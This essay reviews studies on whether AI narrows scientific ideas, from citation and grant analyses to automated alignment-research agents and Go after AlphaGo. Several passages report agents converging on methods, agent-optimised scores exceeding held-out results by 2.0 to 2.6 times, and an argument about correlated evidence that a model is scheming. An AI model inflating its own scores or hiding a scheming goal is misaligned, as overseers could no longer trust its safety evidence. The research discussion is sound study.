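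The evidence for lonely crowds comes from pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. The closest pairs that didn't cite each other were much closer in topic than the closest pairs that did, which suggests that some scientists were duplicating work they didn't know about. However, the sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation between them as pairs with one, and the closest pairs in a larger group tend to be closer by chance alone.

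*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) also found that works that used AI were concentrated on fewer topics than works that used other methods. The study covered 227 million works and used a language model to extract the methods from each abstract, so that papers that only mention AI would not count as using it. Works that used AI also tended to rely on existing statistical frameworks, and journals retracted them more often.

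Castro-Torres and colleagues also compared the abstracts and full texts of about 348,000 articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*. They found AI methods in 2.1% of articles when they searched the abstracts and in 7.6% when they searched the full texts. Some of the extra cases may be false positives. But Hao and colleagues classified papers by title and abstract, so their comparison group probably includes many papers that used AI, which would usually make the measured differences too small.

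### Who adopts AI, and for which questions

The career figures are the part of the *Nature* study most vulnerable to *confounding*, in which something other than AI explains why users and non-users differ. Well-funded laboratories can afford more computing and also publish more, and ambitious scientists may try new methods sooner. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, AI users still did better, so these factors are less likely to explain the whole difference. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

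Part of the gap could come from how Hao and colleagues defined AI users. In their career analysis, a scientist who had published at least one AI paper counted as a user, and scientists who publish more have more chances to do that. Suppose AI had no effect on productivity and 0.75% of papers used it at random. A scientist with ten papers would then have about a 7% chance of counting as a user, and a scientist with 100 papers about a 53% chance. AI users would therefore look far more productive than other scientists.

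The finding about topics may also have arisen because data-rich questions attract AI. Hao and colleagues tested several possible reasons why scientists use AI more on some topics than on others. A topic's popularity, its earlier impact and its priority for funders hardly mattered, but the amount of available data did. This fits Messeri and Crockett's monoculture of knowing if scientists abandon questions with little data in order to use AI. But the same pattern would appear if nobody changed topic and the scientists who adopted AI already had plenty of data. Comparing AI papers with other papers can't show which of these happened.

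The protein-structure program AlphaFold offers a better test because it gave researchers data on many proteins whose structures were unknown. Working out a structure had previously taken long experiments. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on these proteins with research on proteins whose structures were already known. After AlphaFold, basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40% relative to the second, so researchers moved towards proteins they had neglected. Hill and Stein have so far found no such shift in early drug development.

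This is among the best evidence of AI widening a field, because it follows the same proteins before and after AlphaFold arrived and has a comparison group. It also supports the idea that data availability explains the *Nature* result. Scientists study what they have data on, so a tool that supplies missing data can lead them to a wider range of topics. An AI research assistant doesn't usually produce new data of this kind, so we can infer little from AlphaFold about the effect of a chatbot.

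Studies of novelty also seem to contradict Hao and colleagues. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined more than a million publications from 2004 to 2024. AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than other papers to rank in the top tenth on measures that combine novelty with citations. Papers that applied existing AI models did best at combining earlier work in unusual ways, while papers that modified a model for a particular problem did relatively better at introducing new terms.

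Both results could be right, because papers can each be novel and still cover a narrow range as a group. If 100 medical researchers each apply the same kind of neural network to a different disease, every paper may count as an unusual combination of fields, even though the group has used only one method.

### Grant proposals written with AI

Published papers leave out the ideas that never got funding. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2026) came closer to the ideas scientists consider because it includes confidential grant proposals, some of them rejected. Two large US universities provided about 1,600 proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and 4,100 to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The study also covers the public abstracts of about 131,000 grants that the two agencies awarded. All the records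 date from 2021 to 2025.

To detect AI writing, Qian and colleagues took abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them. They used the differences in word frequency between the two versions to estimate what fraction of the sentences in a later abstract had been written or altered by a language model. The estimates rose sharply from 2023. They fell into two clusters, one near zero and the other around 10 to 15%, so some scientists were using AI substantially and others hardly at all. The results were broadly the same when Claude, Gemini or Llama did the rewriting.

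They then measured how distinctive each proposal was by computing the average distance between its embedding and those of all the grants the same agency had funded in the previous year. They ranked this distance against those of the other proposals or awards from the same year as the proposal. A higher percentile meant that the proposal was less like the agency's recently funded work.

Heavier AI use was associated with lower distinctiveness in all four sets of records. Going from light use (the 25th percentile) to heavy use (the 75th) corresponded to a drop in the distinctiveness ranking of about 5 points for NSF awards and about 4 points for NIH awards. These comparisons are between abstracts by the same scientist, so the result doesn't come from scientists with less distinctive work using AI more.

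Because AI tends to use stock phrases, Qian and colleagues tested whether the embeddings had mistaken similar wording for similar ideas. They compared the 2021 abstracts with versions GPT-3.5 had rewritten, which kept the same scientific content. The average distinctiveness was almost identical, so changing the wording alone didn't produce the effect. This is a good check, and few studies of this kind have one. But it doesn't cover other ways AI might change a text, such as when a scientist asks a model to draft an abstract from notes. The draft may include a conventional statement of why the project matters, which could bring the abstract closer to funded work even if the planned experiments are unusual.

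The results differed by agency. At the NIH, proposals with heavy AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to be funded than those with light use. Grants with heavier use also produced about 5% more publications in their first year or two, but not detectably more papers among the most-cited 5% of their field. At the NSF, AI use had no detectable relation to funding or output. Qian and colleagues suggest that the NIH may reward safe projects that yield several papers, but they call this speculation.

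If AI use causes the NIH pattern, the agency should worry, because scientists would have a reason to keep using a tool that makes their proposals more ordinary. Similarly, the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study benefited from AI ideas that made their stories more alike. But the type of proposal could instead determine whether a scientist uses AI, even within one scientist's work. She might let AI draft the renewal of a routine project and write her boldest proposal herself. Her AI-assisted proposals would then be less distinctive, and perhaps easier to fund, even though AI had no influence on her ideas.

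The ranking also can't show whether proposals as a whole became more alike, because the average percentile rank is about 50 every year, however varied the proposals are. The study found that AI-assisted proposals lie closer to the middle than the same scientist's other proposals. If more and more proposals move to the middle, the agencies' range will probably shrink, but that is an inference, and confirming it would require measuring the spread of each year's proposals directly.

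### Do AI users read more widely?

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which together cover physics, mathematics, computer science, biology and the social sciences. They detected AI writing with a method much like the one in the grant study. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that showed clear signs of AI writing, then compared the author's output before and after adoption with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted AI.

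Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. It rose most for authors with Asian names, by almost 90% in some groups, presumably because AI saved them the most effort in writing English. Complex prose also stopped being a sign of good work. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published in a journal or at a conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted.

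The most useful evidence on the range of sources comes from an event that scientists didn't control. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million arXiv views and downloads, which showed whether each reader came from Bing or Google. After the change, compared with Google users, Bing users opened books 26% more often, and the papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

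Authors' reference lists changed in the same direction. After adopting AI, authors were 12% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had about 2% fewer citations. The increase in book citations wasn't statistically significant on SSRN. By contrast, in the audit described earlier, GPT-4 suggested unusually famous papers when it had to give references from memory. The results may differ because Bing's chatbot searched the web, or because scientists don't simply accept what a model suggests.

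These findings count against the fear that AI sends everyone to the same classics. They don't show that collective range increased, because they describe the kind of work people read and cite, not how many different works. For example, a thousand authors could all start citing the same recent, little-cited book. The drop in age is also ambiguous, because references became younger after journals went online too, and Evans (2008) treated that as part of a narrowing. Younger works have also had less time to collect citations, so the drop in age and the drop in citations are partly the same result.

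Kusumegi and colleagues discuss other limits of the study. Scientists choose when to adopt AI, and starting an unfamiliar project might lead someone both to use AI and to cite unfamiliar work. The Bing comparison largely avoids that problem, though the new chatbot may have attracted people with different reading habits. The data end before the release of reasoning models and "deep research" tools, which search and read many documents before they answer.

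### Scientists publishing in more fields

A study of later years also found that scientists' range of fields widened. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedicine. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% more than the earlier trend predicted. In 2025, 35.5% of authors published in a field new to them, up from 30.4% in 2022.

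Zheng and colleagues measured the breadth of the whole group as well as that of individual scientists. Papers became more evenly spread over some 3,000 topics in the major fields. Scientists who left their own field also spread more evenly over other fields, although combinations of biomedicine and engineering grew especially fast. This is direct evidence that the collective range of research in these fields grew during the years when scientists took up chatbots.

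It is much weaker evidence that chatbots caused the growth. Authors whose papers showed more AI writing worked in more fields, but they had already done so before 2023. The gap then widened, so data from 2025 alone could make the entire gap look like an effect of AI. Zheng and colleagues conclude that adventurous scientists were more likely to adopt AI and then became more adventurous, with or without its help.

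Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, compared authors with themselves over time, as the grant study did, using about two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024. They scored papers on the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing its references, as though it had replaced them. Before 2023, authors' papers with more AI-like writing were, if anything, less disruptive than their other papers, but from 2023 they were more disruptive.

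The same papers didn't draw on a correspondingly wider range of fields. In 2022, AI-like writing was associated with a much broader spread of references across fields. By 2024 that association was still positive but less than half as strong. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help scientists recombine work close to their own subject. However, the disruption index measures citation patterns, and a paper can score high because later authors neglect to cite the older work.

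These results are hard to reconcile with the grant study. They may differ because scientists seeking a grant have to persuade a panel, which gives them a reason to stay near what the panel has funded before, while scientists publishing in a new field only need a journal to accept the paper. The populations also differ. The shift to new fields was largest among established scientists and those in poorer countries where English isn't the main language, and Chinese authors probably accounted for much of it. The grant study covers only American funding.

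### The literature as a whole

If AI were already narrowing science substantially, the literature as a whole should show it, no matter which scientists use AI. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they measured the distance between pairs of papers by how little their words and scientific terms overlapped. The average distance hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science, papers had been growing more alike almost steadily since 2015, and this trend slowed slightly after 2021.

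Papers in the health and life sciences became more alike after 2022, mostly because biomedical journals had been making standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions more uniform. Bekkerman and colleagues found that many of the terms the papers shared came from these statements. When they removed 105 such phrases, most of the increase in similarity disappeared. A full-text study that skipped this check would have greatly overstated the narrowing.

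Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found a clear increase in similarity with a different measure. They compared 300 papers a year in each of eight fields with 3,000 papers from the preceding five years, looking for passages with much the same meaning. Because the sample sizes were fixed, growth in the literature shouldn't by itself produce more matches. The share of text that matched an earlier paper was stable at about 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers contained at least one matching passage. The later paper cited the earlier one in only about 5% of cases.

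They also had a language model judge whether matched passages made essentially the same scientific point. It found 155 such pairs in the six years to 2020 and 459 in the next five. So the increase isn't only in similar phrasing, although two papers can make the same point in one passage and still have different main ideas.

The average distance between all pairs of papers can miss near-copies that a search for close matches would find. A set of 100 papers contains 4,950 pairs. If ten papers become near-copies of ten others, only ten of those pairs become close matches, and the average distance barely changes. The literature may therefore contain more repetition without covering fewer topics.

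AI probably didn't start the increase, which began in 2021, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Doron-Arad and Mossel think language models are a plausible reason for the later, steeper part, but they didn't test this. Neither study rules out a future change. Papers published in 2025 often report projects that began before many scientists used chatbots for ideas. Even in June and July 2026, developing ideas and hypotheses accounted for only about 7% of scientific requests to ChatGPT, according to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026).

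### AI as a fashionable subject

AI can also make research more alike because so many people want to study it. Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden describe this happening in the social and behavioural sciences in *AI is turning research into a scientific monoculture*, a 2026 comment in *Communications Psychology*. They write that conferences, journals and funding calls increasingly concern generative AI, that many academics now call themselves AI researchers, and that every project has an "AI angle". They accept that AI is an important subject for psychologists but object to how much of the field's attention it takes up.

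The fashion for studying AI is separate from the effect of scientists sharing a tool. A psychologist who interviews people about chatbots adds to the fashion even if she never uses one. A fish ecologist who asks ChatGPT which hypothesis to test may be steered towards the same idea as other fish ecologists, but she isn't adding to the fashion. The fashion would have much the same effect even if every AI model gave perfectly varied advice, and it could end when funders move on to another subject.

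The comment relies on experience and includes no count of topics. The best support for it comes from computer science, where Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the long decline in variety to researchers concentrating on deep learning and, later, generative AI. That shift began years before anyone could ask a chatbot for a research idea, so interest in AI as a subject of study must have caused most of the decline.

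Studies that identify AI research by keyword search mix the two effects. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that in engineering and the physical sciences, and in the social sciences and humanities, more papers mention AI than use it as a method. A keyword search would count both kinds. Even a study that separates use from mention can partly measure fashion, because a chemist may add a neural network to a project mainly to make it look current.

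An effect of using AI tools should also appear in research that isn't about AI. By that test, the grant study by Qian and colleagues is the strongest evidence in these records that the tools have an effect. They removed AI-related terms from their detector so that proposals about AI wouldn't be counted as written with AI, and heavier use of AI in writing was still associated with less distinctive proposals. The pattern was broadly similar across scientific fields, most of which don't focus on AI.

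## Evidence from AI agents that do alignment research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as people intend. It includes training methods that correct bad behaviour, such as deceiving users, and tests that help developers decide whether a model is safe to release.

Shared blind spots are especially dangerous in this field because the tool helps judge the safety of its successors. If a model overlooks one kind of failure and researchers rely on it to check the next model, the next model may be released with that failure and then help check the one after. Some of this work has already begun. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes how Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an automated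 audit of ten kinds of bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Automated researchers also leave better evidence about narrowing than people do, because their logs contain every idea they tried.

### Nine agents, one open problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of training a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

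The models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. A training method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have if trained on the correct answers. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

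Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent had its own workspace, where it proposed ideas, ran experiments and submitted results for scoring. Teammates posted their findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code. In one team, each agent got a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents in the other team chose their own directions.

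To track the range of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every proposal into one of eleven families, including self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering, changes to the loss function and a category for everything else. At each step they calculated the entropy of the families that the agents were working on. With nine agents, it works like this:

| How nine agents divide over the families | Entropy, in bits | Effective number of families |
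|---|---|---|
| All nine in one | 0 | 1 |
| Six, two and one | 1.22 | 2.3 |
| Three, three and three | 1.58 | 3 |
| All in different ones | 3.17 | 9 |

Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families of approaches, such as self-training, and the entropy fell sharply, while the agents with directions stayed spread out. The team with directions also made faster progress and reached a score of 0.97 after five days, or 800 hours of combined agent time. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that the team without directions still scored almost three times as high as the humans, which would be a little under 0.7.

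The narrower team did worse than the broader one but far better than the people. Anyone who had run only the narrower team would have seen a great success and had no reason to suspect that a broader team would have done better.

The experiment is weaker evidence on whether AI is narrower than people. Nobody measured the range of ideas that nine human researchers would have tried, and two people tuning four known methods are not a comparable group. The entropy also measures only how varied the agents' ideas are at a given moment. Nine agents that moved together through all eleven families would have zero entropy at every moment, even though they had covered every family by the end.

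It's also unclear whether the agents converged because they were copies of one model or because they read the same forum. Earlier development runs, which the researchers didn't repeat at full scale, suggest that the shared model was the reason. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before there were any results to copy, the pool was also heavily skewed towards a few directions such as self-training. Extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

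### Starting from experienced researchers' ideas

The August study covered ten alignment failures that have public tests, such as *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users instead of telling them the truth. For each failure, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train a small model out of it. Each team worked until its results stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

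Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had published a paper on one of the failures. The participants could spend up to eight hours on each idea. For each idea, the researchers started a new run in which the agents had to implement it faithfully before trying to improve on it. These 30 runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction.

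In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether a variety of human ideas would help. The task was to stop a model from answering harmful requests that users had disguised, known as jailbreaks. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one idea for all five agents, and some with a different idea for each agent. The researchers ran each type seven times.

The teams with five different ideas started out broader, with an entropy of 1.9 bits (effectively 3.7 method families), compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams with a single idea. But this advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals. By the second half of the runs, all three types of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families out of a possible eight. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was well within chance.

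The agents converged similarly on most of the other failures. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner call each failure a "method monoculture" and attribute the convergence to whichever method dominates the published literature. On two failures, though, the agents switched to another method midway because it was scoring better, which looks more like justified agreement than habit.

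### Why directions helped in April but not in August

Most of the August comparison tested something different from the April experiment, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. That part of the comparison gave all the agents in a team the same human idea, which can improve on a poor starting point but can't make the agents explore different ideas. The directions in the April experiment were too vague to be good ideas in themselves. They probably helped because they gave each of nine copies of one model a different place to start.

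The jailbreak experiment did give agents different ideas, so its result needs another explanation. Several parts of the setup pushed its agents back toward similar ideas. Before each proposal, they started a new session and read a leaderboard of all the team's methods and a literature survey that other Claude agents had written for everyone. They could also drop the human idea after giving it a fair try. The April agents had a forum too, but apparently they had no common reading list and didn't start a new session before each idea.

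The problems also differed. Researchers have studied jailbreaks heavily, and much of the remaining gain may come from refining a method that already works. Weak-to-strong supervision is more open, and models of collective search predict that variety helps on such problems. Across the August runs, the breadth of a team's ideas had no clear relation to its progress. Teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner take this as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one, but early gains are easier in almost any search.

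Perhaps the human ideas weren't very different from what the agents would have tried without them. AI judges rated how new each idea was on a scale of 1 to 100. On sycophancy, the human ideas scored 36 and the agents' winning method scored 39. On power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea shared the same core of training the model to give the same honest answer with or without pressure. Participants could also use AI assistants to find papers and write up their ideas, as long as the concept was their own, so AI may already have influenced some of the human ideas.

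The agents could produce less familiar ideas when they had to. In two further runs, a judge model rejected every proposal it didn't rate as surprising enough, and the novelty of the winning methods rose to 64 and 66. These methods did at least as well as the usual ones on the tests the agents were trying to improve. In a separate audit, the unusual method was much safer than the usual one for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. So the model can produce a wider range of ideas than it suggests by default, though more novel ideas aren't reliably better.

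All this rests on small samples. The April result comes from comparing just two teams. Wen and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the entropy by resampling individual agents, which treats the agents as independent even though they read one another's posts. Luck could account for some of the difference. The August study is better, but seven runs of each type on a single failure could easily miss a modest benefit. Every agent in both studies was a Claude model, so neither study can show whether a team of models from several companies would have stayed more varied.

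### Two runs, the same strategy

If copies of a model tend towards the same ideas, separate teams of copies should too, even when the teams can't read each other's work. Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, has some evidence of this. It ran teams of four to six Claude agents on alignment tasks, usually for about 16 hours, and repeated two of the runs from scratch.

On one task, the agents decided that the test of their progress was too easy to be informative, so they built harder ones. This surprised the researchers, who ran the task again with one agent fewer. The second team came to the same conclusion, built its own harder tests and tried strategies equivalent to the first team's.

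The other task was to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety are spreading to the researchers who use it. For the second run, Arcadia changed the model from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and also changed the number of agents and the running time. Both teams still looked into Inspect, a program for testing AI models, and found that one of its test sets had a Claude model written into the code. Without anyone suggesting it, both then calculated the percentage of changes to Inspect that Claude had written and made this their main evidence.

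The agreement in the first case could be justified, because the test was too easy and a good human team might well have noticed. The second case is harder to explain that way, because two teams running on different models chose the same unlikely place to look for signs of what researchers believe, out of many possible ones. However, each of the two tasks was repeated only once, all the models came from one company, and there were no human teams for comparison.

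If this happens often, a second team's result confirms little when both teams run on the same model or on close relatives.

### Counting one piece of evidence ten times

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute explain how this could lead to disaster even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their argument concerns a developer who, before releasing a new model, has to estimate the probability that it is *scheming*, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal.

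Developers can't safely test whether a model would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, probes of the model's internal workings and experiments on weaker models. Each piece of evidence is uncertain, so they need many. The combined evidence is weaker if all the pieces could be wrong for the same reason.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three such reasons. First, research papers often use the same methods and assumptions. Second, their reviewers share biases. Third, AI agents doing the research may have the same weights, training data and training process, so a bias that one picked up in training is likely to be in the others. Only the third reason is new to automated research, which is why Bowkis and colleagues think it may be more correlated than human research.

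In one thought experiment, ten papers by AI agents each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave and the theory is wrong, all ten may fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that the model is safe start out even and each paper alone would triple them. Ten independent papers would leave less than one chance in 59,000 that the model is unsafe. If the papers are all right or all wrong together, they count as one, and the chance is one in four. Partial overlap also weakens the evidence greatly. Ten papers whose errors correlate at 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones, by the formula for correlated advisers.

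A developer who knew how the papers overlapped could correct for it. But some of the overlap will be invisible, and it may exist across a group of papers without showing up between any two of them. Agents also produce so much research that there is more overlap to find. An agent could pick out the few most important papers to make the research as a whole easier to judge, but the developer would then depend on that agent's selection.

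In most sciences, researchers eventually find and correct their mistakes. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on finding their mistakes in time, because a developer who wrongly concludes that a model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the error.

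The logic is sound, and the main uncertainty is the size of the effect. Bowkis and colleagues say that AI research *may* be more correlated than human research, but they don't measure the correlation. The convergence in Anthropic's experiments doesn't measure it either, because agents that all choose the same method could all be right. Begin and colleagues come closer, since they found correlated errors between copies of one model, but those errors weren't on research questions. No comparable figure exists for human alignment researchers, and without one we can't tell whether AI is worse.

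### What scores and held-out tests can catch

The usual reply is to give agents tasks with objective scores. If a test shows whether a method works, it doesn't matter how many agents agreed on the method. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures with existing tests partly for this reason. Bowkis and colleagues accept that such tasks are easier to check, but they worry more about tasks where human judgment is systematically unreliable, such as deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a large one, or whether a body of research is broad enough.

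However, an objective score doesn't keep the search broad. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeatedly edit the code for training or prompting a small model, keeping only the edits that improved a score. Over 500 rounds on four tasks, the agents' edits varied as much as ever in which lines of code they changed, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%. The agents were strongly biased toward certain edits from the start, such as adjusting how fast the model learns, and keeping whatever raised the score strengthened that bias.

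By round 300, the improvement in the agents' own score was 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the improvement on separate tests. A rising score can therefore hide both this exaggeration and the narrowing, and checking how much the code is changing would not detect the narrowing. The narrowing did not necessarily cause the exaggeration, since long optimisation against any one score tends to inflate it.

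The *held-out tests*, whose scores the agents hadn't been trying to improve, revealed the exaggeration. Such tests were useful in the Anthropic studies too. In April, the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, two subjects the agents hadn't worked on. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's full training system, they found no improvement beyond chance.

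In August, a team that worked on a single test closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Its method closed 2.0% of the gap on one related test and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. Teams that worked on three to five tests at once did much better. For all ten failures, their top method beat the untrained model on a test the teams had never seen.

Held-out tests therefore address the worry about agreement well, but only for failures that somebody has thought to test. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of the August study, acknowledges this limit in its title and warns that the results may not carry over to research that is harder to check.

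The checks also need to be independent of the researchers, and in the August study they were only partly so. Most of the benchmarks came from outside groups, but Claude models did much of the other work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 surveyed the literature and conducted and judged the final audits, while Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods and checked the code. A problem that Claude models tend to overlook could therefore have passed through several of these steps.

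### A field that was already uniform

People who worry about correlated AI research may also be comparing it with a more varied human field than the one that exists. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *intellectual diversity in ai safety*, complains that insiders hardly listen to newcomers who haven't absorbed "all of Superintelligence and some of Yudkowsky", meaning a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. The post argues that people with similar intellectual backgrounds are more likely to make correlated mistakes.

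Outsiders contributed to the separation. Until recently, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe", the AI professor David Krueger told Transformer for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. The field also has little contact with AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two. The study covered over 6,000 papers, according to a 2025 preprint.

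In a survey described in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally didn't think that current research covers the full range of plausible approaches. They were also very accurate at predicting which approaches their colleagues considered promising.

None of this measures whether human alignment researchers make the same mistakes. Their methods vary widely, from the mathematics of idealised agents to close inspection of trained networks. But the reply is partly right, because the agents in the August study converged on methods that people had made dominant in the literature. The harm from a shared tool also depends on how correlated people's errors were without it, as Hedden and Raghavan argued about hiring.

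Even if alignment researchers already had similar ideas before they used AI agents, that is little reassurance about safety. Reviewers who learned their assumptions from the same papers as the agents are less likely to catch what the agents miss.

### Do researchers adopt an assistant's framing?

Models could narrow the range of ideas in alignment through conversation as well as automated research. Alignment researchers talk to assistants throughout the day, and might gradually adopt a model's way of describing the problem, including its assessment of how safe it and similar models are.

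Very little is known about whether AI research assistants narrow the range of ideas experts consider. Arcadia's agents produced blog posts saying that they do, but the researchers had assigned the agents that conclusion, so the posts are not evidence for it. The agents' main finding, the amount of code that Claude contributed to Inspect, shows that people who build safety tools use Claude, but not that they have adopted its opinions.

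The remaining evidence is mainly anecdotal. People in the field have discussed colleagues who became much more optimistic about alignment after long conversations with recent models, and some worry about staff at AI companies, who may spend more time with the models than anyone else. A model could have convinced these people of something false, or they could have learned something true about it that shorter tests miss. Outside observers would see the same change of opinion in either case.

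## Cases in which AI gave experts ideas they had not considered

AI models' research proposals are generally less varied than human papers. But a single proposal that no expert would have made can widen the range of ideas a field considers, even if the rest are ordinary. Professional players of the board game Go have been learning from programs stronger than themselves for almost ten years, so Go offers an unusually long record of what happens after such a proposal. In 2026, AI systems also solved well-known problems in mathematics and computer science, some with answers experts hadn't expected.

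### Go after AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Professionals themselves could start learning from such programs in February 2017, when one called Leela became public.

In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues measured AI's effect on human Go play using more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored a move's quality by using a superhuman program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's own choice. Their novelty score was higher the earlier a player made a move that departed from older games. According to Scientific American, quality had stayed roughly level for 66 years and began to climb after 2016 and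 2017, while novelty rose sharply at the same time. New moves were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo, but were associated with better play afterwards.

It is less clear whether the players were having new ideas or memorising the program's. Shin and colleagues argued against memorisation because players' moves also improved after they had left the sequences they were likely to have memorised. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale, in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, objects that this does not rule out memorisation, because a Go player can learn a sequence for one corner and use it on a board that nobody has seen before. *PGD* (2022), a data set of professional games, supports this objection. After 2016, players chose the program's preferred move much more often in the first 50 moves of a game, where imitation is easiest, but the increase was far smaller later. Even if most of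 the new moves were copies, professionals were now considering moves they had previously ignored.

### New patterns, but fewer of them

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that people often confuse novelty, or difference from what came before, with diversity. If every player drops 20 old openings for the same new one, each player's first game with it is novel, but the group's diversity has collapsed.

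*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight alternating moves in a corner in about 52,500 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. After the AI program Leela was released, a pattern that had almost never appeared before became the most common, and its share soon reached 18.7%. The four most common patterns in any year had together made up 8% to 13% of the total for about 15 years, but their share rose to as much as 37% after the release. The sum of the squared shares rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, so the effective number of patterns fell from about 200 to 20.

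The best players converged the most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. The program doesn't explain its moves, and Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at working out why they are good. This weakens the hope that experts will keep their variety by seeing through bad suggestions, because the program's suggestions were good and the players best able to judge them adopted them most.

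Some of the agreement is justified. A standard corner pattern is supposed to give both players equal chances, and the new patterns do this better than the old ones, at least by the programs' own estimates. Professionals also came to spend less time on these patterns and more on the later, less predictable part of the game, where their choices may still vary a lot. The study has no comparison group of professionals without access to a program, but AI is the most likely cause because the change came abruptly after a long period of stability.

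In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024, mostly by their first two moves. The diversity of these openings fell to low points in 1996 and 2012, before AlphaGo existed, and rose moderately after it arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but soon stabilised, and no new family of openings appeared. Beheim links the earlier decline to a change in who played whom, as a few large communities of players replaced many small ones.

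The two studies can both be right because they measure different stages of the game. Players may start a game in slightly more ways than in 2012 and still follow fewer sequences once a fight begins in a corner. Beheim's data give some support to this, since one major family of openings gained a great many branches in the internet years and then lost branches after superhuman programs arrived.

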